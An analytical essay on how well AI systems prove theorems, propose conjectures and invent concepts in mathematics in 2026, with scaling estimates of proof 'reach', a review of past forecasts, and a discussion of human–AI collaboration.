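Machines have a much weaker record of proposing mathematics than of proving it. In April 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside searches through a space somebody had defined in advance. The unit distance result a month later made that remark out of date for open problems, but Erdős, not a machine, had posed the question.

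Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models rate five discovery systems against ten criteria. Minimo starts from simple axioms and looks for conjectures that it can only just prove. Lilo finds repeated patterns in programs and turns them into definitions. Fermat proposes conjectures and definitions in elementary mathematics, Graffiti proposes inequalities about networks, and AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for better constructions. The table gives the ratings on two criteria, in the order Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.4 Pro.

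| System | Proposes new definitions | Produces a research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Minimo | no, no, no | partly, no, partly |
| Lilo | yes, yes, partly | partly, no, no |
| Fermat | yes, yes, yes | partly, partly, partly |
| Graffiti | no, yes, no | no, no, no |
| AlphaEvolve | no, yes, partly | partly, partly, partly |

None of the 15 ratings for research programmes is a clear yes. The ratings are weak evidence because the judges often disagreed. For example, the three models answered "partly", "yes" and "no" when asked whether AlphaEvolve could keep expanding its knowledge by building on its own discoveries. The table also leaves out the general-purpose models behind the famous proofs of 2026.

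Graffiti has the best record of later use, since its conjectures led to many published papers. However, its users choose which objects and properties it considers. People also did much of the work in a 2021 project by Alex Davies and colleagues, who trained models to find relationships between properties of knots. The models detected a pattern, which mathematicians turned into a conjecture. The mathematicians then corrected the conjecture and proved it.

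Less supervised systems have done worse. According to *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), machine-generated conjectures often reduce immediately to known problems and so fail two criteria of the *Birch test*, a standard for such conjectures whose criteria include non-triviality. The paper praises Davies and colleagues for having experts judge significance, but argues that nobody could repeat such judgements across large numbers of conjectures.

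Automated scoring is repeatable, but it can fail to measure whether a conjecture is interesting. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) describes a system that aims at "the next Riemann Hypothesis". The system scores candidates out of ten for qualities such as potential significance, but its final statistics cover only whether the statement is readable by Lean, formally new and non-trivial, and a conjecture could pass all three checks without interesting anyone.

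Scoring a conjecture by its resemblance to human work causes the opposite problem. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) includes instructions for grading a generated conjecture when a particular theorem is expected. The grader should consider whether the conjecture is new, relevant and plausible in simple cases. But many conjectures that differ greatly from the expected theorem, without being clearly bad, get 0.5 out of 1, even though some could be better ideas than the human author's.

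### New combinations and new concepts

The best-known machine proofs of 2026 mostly combined existing ideas. The unit distance proof, for example, combined Erdős's grid with number-field towers. Hadari and Koberda also find unexpected conceptual connections in many of OpenAI's October manuscripts. Making such connections is an achievement, but inventing the idea of a group seems to be a different kind, because it gave people new things to ask about.

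When a new idea appears, it is hard to tell a central concept from a clever combination of known ideas. Galois built his groups from rearrangements of an equation's solutions, which Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied about 60 years earlier, so his theory could have passed for a clever combination when he wrote it down. Groups became a central concept because people went on using them for problems Galois had never considered, such as classifying crystals.

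In practice, a concept differs from a combination in that it keeps making other work easier, while a combination may be useful in only one proof. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof could still turn out to be a concept. The extension that Axiom Math announced is only weak evidence of this, because it concerns close relatives of Riemann's function. Use in a distant branch of mathematics would be much better evidence. The shortened version of the proof doesn't settle the question either, since a compact proof may still contain nothing reusable.

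### Whether people will keep this advantage

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted in a lecture that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. He expected it to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. He thinks AI is best suited to finding proofs for questions people have already formulated, with concepts they have already developed.

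Klainerman's most specific argument is about training. Developers train a model by rewarding it for getting closer to an objective, and he asks what the objective would have been for discovering calculus. He also points out that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced the ideas. He thinks people draw on bodily experience and on contact with physics, which has often given mathematicians questions they would never have imagined by themselves.

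The first argument would also imply that evolution could not have produced brains that discovered calculus, because evolution had no objective for that either. The second argument would also have counted against machines finding difficult proofs. The point about physics is stronger, but people could give machines problems from physics too.

Klowden and Tao have a better reason to expect machines to lag. A proof checker can check a proof in minutes or hours, so a model can practise proving theorems millions of times. It can't practise inventing definitions in the same way if judging each one takes 30 years. Developers could speed this up by training a model only on mathematics written before some date and rewarding it for definitions that people later adopted. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest training models on such limited material to compare the models' discoveries with human ones. But a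 model rewarded only for matching history would get no credit for a good concept that people never found.

For now, the lack of a widely used machine-made concept is only weak evidence for Klainerman's view, because the models that found the famous proofs have existed for months and useful concepts have often taken decades to spread. The slow feedback is a good reason to expect machines to take longer with concepts than with proofs, but no reason to think they will never catch up.

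A blind comparison would give an earlier answer. In each of several fields, mathematicians and a machine could submit the same number of questions and definitions, with a page on why each one matters. Without a limit on submissions, the machine could produce 100,000 questions and leave people to find the good ones. An editor would rewrite all the submissions in one style, because experts might otherwise recognise the machine's prose. Specialists would then compare one human proposal with one machine proposal at a time and say which they would rather work on. With 200 independent pairs, the machine would have to win about 57 per cent for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

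Five years later, the organisers could count how often people unconnected to the authors had used each proposal, and whether they had used it outside its original field. They should keep the authorship secret until then, because mathematicians might avoid a machine's definition on principle or adopt it for the publicity. They should count use by machines separately, because an AI system could use its own definition a million times in an afternoon, which would be very little evidence that people had found it illuminating.

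## Estimating how much further machines could go

Nobody has enough evidence yet to forecast how well machines will invent concepts or choose questions, but their record at finding proofs is long enough for a rough estimate of how they will do at that. Hint length, the number of bits of guidance an expert would need to find a proof, measures how hard the proof is to find. A machine's *reach* is the greatest hint length among the proofs it can find without a hint.

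How far a machine can go in mathematics depends on how much computing it gets for each problem and how well it, or someone helping it, chooses what to try. How much mathematics it produces also depends on how much work it takes to check the answers, how many problems are within its reach, and how much people can absorb.

### The evidence on each input

Spending on a single problem already varies by a factor of more than ten thousand. Astra solved two of Epoch's Erdős conjectures for less than $300 each, while the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* reports Sébastien Bubeck's estimate that the proof cost roughly 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results. A thousandfold increase alone amounts to about 10 bits.

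Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's whole September run would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If spending on one problem then grew tenfold a year, it would reach $6.5 billion after three years. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* estimates that all the academic mathematicians in the United States together earn at most $4–5 billion a year. So further growth in computing will have to come mostly from lower prices.

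There is much less evidence about the quality of guidance. One clue comes from the first round of First Proof, the test made of unpublished research results. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's about six, but each solved several that the other couldn't, so together they must have solved at least seven. If success depended only on the amount of searching, both systems would mostly have solved the same problems, the ones with the shortest hints. Each system therefore probably still had a lot to gain from better guidance.

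Checking a proof written in Lean takes little effort, apart from making sure that the formal statement is the right one. People have to check other proofs themselves, which can be slow. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told Nature that AI models can produce convincing work in which a mistake takes a long time to find. OpenAI has retracted some of its 722 October manuscripts because of errors, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*.

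Suppose a model produces 1,000 informal proofs, of which 10 are right, and a specialist needs a day to reject each wrong one. Rejecting all the wrong ones would take 990 days, or about four working years. Ten times as many attempts of the same quality would take about 40 working years to check, so more computing is not much use if the machine can't filter out its own mistakes.

The supply of problems within reach changes as machines solve them. When Thomas Bloom started his list of Erdős problems, he hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting ones, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The problems left on any such list get harder on average, so the number solved each month can fall even while machines improve. But a new proof can also bring other problems within reach. The Decoder reports that a week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit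 distance conjecture, human researchers adapted the main technique from that proof to disprove another major conjecture.

People already struggle to absorb the results. James Maynard told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of the 722 manuscripts, one person would need about 30 years to get through them all. If the number of manuscripts then grew tenfold each year for three years, understanding the new batch would take 30,000 people a full year. This limits how much people can help the machines, because it is hard to guide a search one doesn't understand, but it doesn't directly limit the machines themselves, which can build on a Lean theorem that nobody has read.

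### Five years of tenfold growth

Suppose a machine can make 1,000 attempts at a problem, which is worth about 10 bits. Suppose its judgement is worth another 10 bits, meaning that it needs about a thousandth as many attempts as a blind search would. With $N$ attempts and judgement worth $J$ bits, its reach is

$$\log_2 N + J$$

or 20 bits at the start. If the number of attempts grows tenfold a year and judgement doesn't improve, reach grows by about 3.3 bits a year. After five years the machine can make 100 million attempts, and its reach is 36.6 bits.

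If judgement also improves, so that each year's model needs half as many attempts as the last to find the same proof, reach grows by one more bit a year, or by three more if each model needs an eighth as many.

Judgement may also be worth more on problems with longer hints. A machine that is good at choosing the next step can use that ability at every step, so it might supply a fixed share of any hint rather than a fixed number of bits. If it supplies a share $g$, the search has to supply only the rest, and reach is

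$$\frac{\log_2 N}{1-g}$$

With 1,000 attempts and a share of one half, this also gives 20 bits, so the two kinds of judgement would look the same today but very different in five years. The last column of the table is based on 100 hypothetical open problems, the first needing a hint of 21 bits, the next 22 bits, and so on up to 120.

| Judgement over the five years | Reach at the end, in bits | Problems solved |
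|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 bits | 36.6 | 16 |
| Gains 1 bit a year | 41.6 | 21 |
| Gains 3 bits a year | 51.6 | 31 |
| Always supplies half of the hint | 53.2 | 33 |
| Share rises from half to three-quarters | 106.3 | 86 |

Every row assumes the same computing, so a forecast based on computing alone leaves out the assumption that matters most, which is the one about judgement. Nobody has measured judgement well enough to choose between the rows.

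Epoch's test gives a very rough check on the most pessimistic row. Spending about ten times as much as in the official run, or more than $220,000, raised Astra's total from two solutions to five. At that rate, going from five to the 17 solved by the end of October would take four more tenfold increases, or about $2.2 billion. It's very unlikely that anyone spent that much on Bloom's list in two months, so most of the rise probably came from better models. But three extra solutions are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the 17 include solutions from anyone.

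The scenario may also overestimate the benefit of more computing. If 90 per cent of the extra attempts only repeat earlier ideas, ten times as many attempts produce only 1.9 times as many different ones, a gain of less than one bit. And if deeper problems need attempts that are ten times as long, a tenfold increase in computing allows no extra attempts.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows the hint lengths of open problems. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the proof once it exists. The even spread of hint lengths in the table is invented. If most famous problems needed hints of more than 200 bits, every row would show almost no progress on them.

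### How past forecasts did

In 2000 Timothy Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics while people concentrated on deeper ideas. According to The Decoder, he thought it was unlikely to last long, because during the next century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure research completely. In April 2026 a Carnegie Mellon University team that had solved a problem by combining language models with formal proof wrote that the golden age was beginning. Gowers got the order of events right, but his forecast covered a century, so it was unlikely to have been proved wrong by 2026.

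Forecasts with dates have been less accurate. When OpenAI's model o1 was new, Epoch AI interviewed several leading mathematicians. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years. Less than two years later, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, though OpenAI's staff had chosen the problem.

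Litt's bet is the most useful case because its terms were fairly precise. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded an AI company, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered odds of 3:1, which made sense only if he put Besiroglu's chance of winning below 25 per cent. By February 2026, 11 months later and with four years left, he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

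*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets narrower terms. The papers must be in number theory and meet the standard of the journal Annals of Mathematics. Each can use up to $100,000 of computing, with no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge. Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function may already come close to meeting these terms. It is in number theory, the person prompting Claude mostly typed encouragement, and the 31 million tokens would cost about $1,600 at Astra's prices.

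Litt also wrote in July 2025 that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025), but he added that the obstacles might fall soon. The proof came 16 months later. Most forecasts had been less careful than his. The forecasting site Metaculus still predicted 2035 just before the announcement, and had predicted the 2040s as recently as July, according to TheZvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

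All these forecasts were too slow, which is a good reason to distrust the next cautious one. But people like to collect sceptics' failures, and a bold forecast can be right by luck. TheZvi also quotes a story posted in July 2026 in which the Riemann hypothesis falls on 21 November, the same day the Lean and Mathlib groups certified the real proof, and Gödel's theorem falls the following February.

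### Forecasts from late 2026

Within a week of the Riemann announcement, traders on a real-money market raised the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50. They gave a 16 per cent chance of a verified answer before the end of 2026, then 37 days away. TheZvi thought traders had overreacted about the near term but were too pessimistic about 2029 and later. The near-term odds do look too high. Complexity theorists have proved that some broad families of known techniques can't settle P versus NP, so settling it may take a much longer hint than the Riemann hypothesis did.

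Litt was also expecting further progress by August. According to Noahpinion, he wrote that models couldn't yet do certain kinds of high-quality research, but that doing so was a matter of "(not too much) time".

Forecasts of levelling off have been vaguer. In July Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, told reporters that people would supply new theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details. He also predicted, in a quote published by Understanding AI, that people will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger, which makes his forecast almost impossible to disprove. In August Gowers thought that models might struggle with problems requiring a good "nose", but he expected them to keep improving very quickly and probably overcome this difficulty. After the Riemann proof, a mathematics professor writing for CNA still thought that today's AI wouldn't have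 come up with the questions behind some important recent mathematics.

Greg Burnham, who works on AI tests at Epoch, thought in the summer that the evidence was consistent with both a ceiling on new ideas and continued progress. The autumn's results make a low ceiling on proofs hard to defend. They are much weaker evidence about theories, because people had posed all the famous questions.

### What people add to machines

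A correct 10-bit hint replaces a thousandfold increase in computing, so a mathematician who supplies one can add as much as about $300,000 of value to a $300 run, and as much as $6.5 billion to a run the size of Navier–Stokes. Correct hints are therefore worth more on bigger runs, but they become worthless once the machine can supply them itself, and a wrong hint wastes the run. Borcherds told Epoch AI that he expects a short period in which people and AI produce proofs together, after which human intervention will only make the results worse.

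There seems to be no controlled trial of mathematicians working with and without current AI systems, so the evidence is mostly their own reports. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London wrote on X that in one day with GPT-5.5 Pro he did routine work that would previously have taken weeks. But if half of a 20-week project is routine and AI makes that half ten times faster, the project still takes 11 weeks.

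Such reports can mislead. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Tristan Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a model could now do in a month the work behind his and Alpöge's three papers, some 245 pages of rough drafts. But the pair had already worked on the problem for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, before their breakthrough in August. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools are now out of date and programming isn't mathematics, but it is worrying that the programmers misjudged their own speed.

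Machines can also create work for mathematicians. *Even more on AI and math* is a first-hand account by a researcher whose open problem a colleague solved with AI. The machine's proof gave the researcher a direction and confidence about the answer, which led to a new proof. AI also gave useful comments on the new proof, but the whole process took so long that other work fell behind.

Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress in July. Most of their uses of AI extended what they knew, and the most common was learning techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, said he would once have had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it applied to his problem. Using AI this way partly removes the obstacle that kept people working on unit distances from using number theorists' towers. It closes part of the gap between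 people and the optimum, and would do so even if machines later passed every mathematician.

### Which other skills resemble mathematics

Machines have had so much room to improve in mathematics partly because results are easy to check, the work needs no experiments, and it involves long chains of reasoning. Other skills share these features to different degrees.

| Skill | Cheap checking | No experiments needed | Long chains of reasoning |
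|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in software | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing large programs | partly | mostly | yes |
| Theoretical physics | partly | no | yes |
| Developing drugs | no | no | yes |
| Forecasting elections | no | yes | rarely |

Software security should resemble mathematics most closely, because an attack either works or doesn't. Large programs resemble it a little less, because tests can show that a program meets its specification but not that users wanted it. In physics, a machine could work out a theory's consequences very quickly and still have to wait years for telescope observations to test them.

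Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because there is no definite test of how well a wedding is planned.

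Better reasoning soon stops helping where data or chance sets the limit. Suppose one drug cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 50 per cent, and doctors give each to 50 people. The better drug will come out ahead only about 84 per cent of the time, counting half of the ties. If the doctors know nothing else about the drugs, no reasoner can pick the better one more reliably than that. Raising the figure to 99 per cent takes about 265 patients per drug.

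But people can mistake a limit on their reasoning for a limit on the data. MRI scans once required patients to lie still for half an hour or more while the machine collected enough measurements. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed that a technique called compressed sensing could reconstruct the image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary, as CNA explains. Those fewer measurements had always contained enough information, so there was room to improve even though the data had seemed to set the limit.

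### What a ceiling would look like

A fall in the number of published results would be poor evidence of a limit, because companies might have cut their spending or the easier problems might have run out. Even a long plateau can mislead, as it did in professional Go before 2016.

A better test would be to give several generations of models the same budget on freshly chosen open problems of similar difficulty. If each new model needed as many attempts as the one before, the models' judgement would have stopped improving, and they could solve more problems only by using more computing. It would also help to measure how much computing a mathematician's hint saves. If a hint still reduced the computing needed by a factor of a thousand five years from now, machines would be failing to learn something that people can do.

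Which problems the machines fail on would also matter. In First Proof's first round, one system often succeeded where the other failed, so the two had not reached a shared limit. If systems with different designs and training all began to fail on the same problems, a common obstacle would be more likely. If those problems were also the ones with long hints, and machines still hadn't produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 cap set result, Gowers's hurdle would be the natural explanation.

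None of this would show that machines had reached the optimum, since a different method might get past the obstacle. If they had reached it, one would also expect their proofs to be hard to improve. In November 2026 their proofs were far from that point, as the drastic shortening of the Riemann proof showed.
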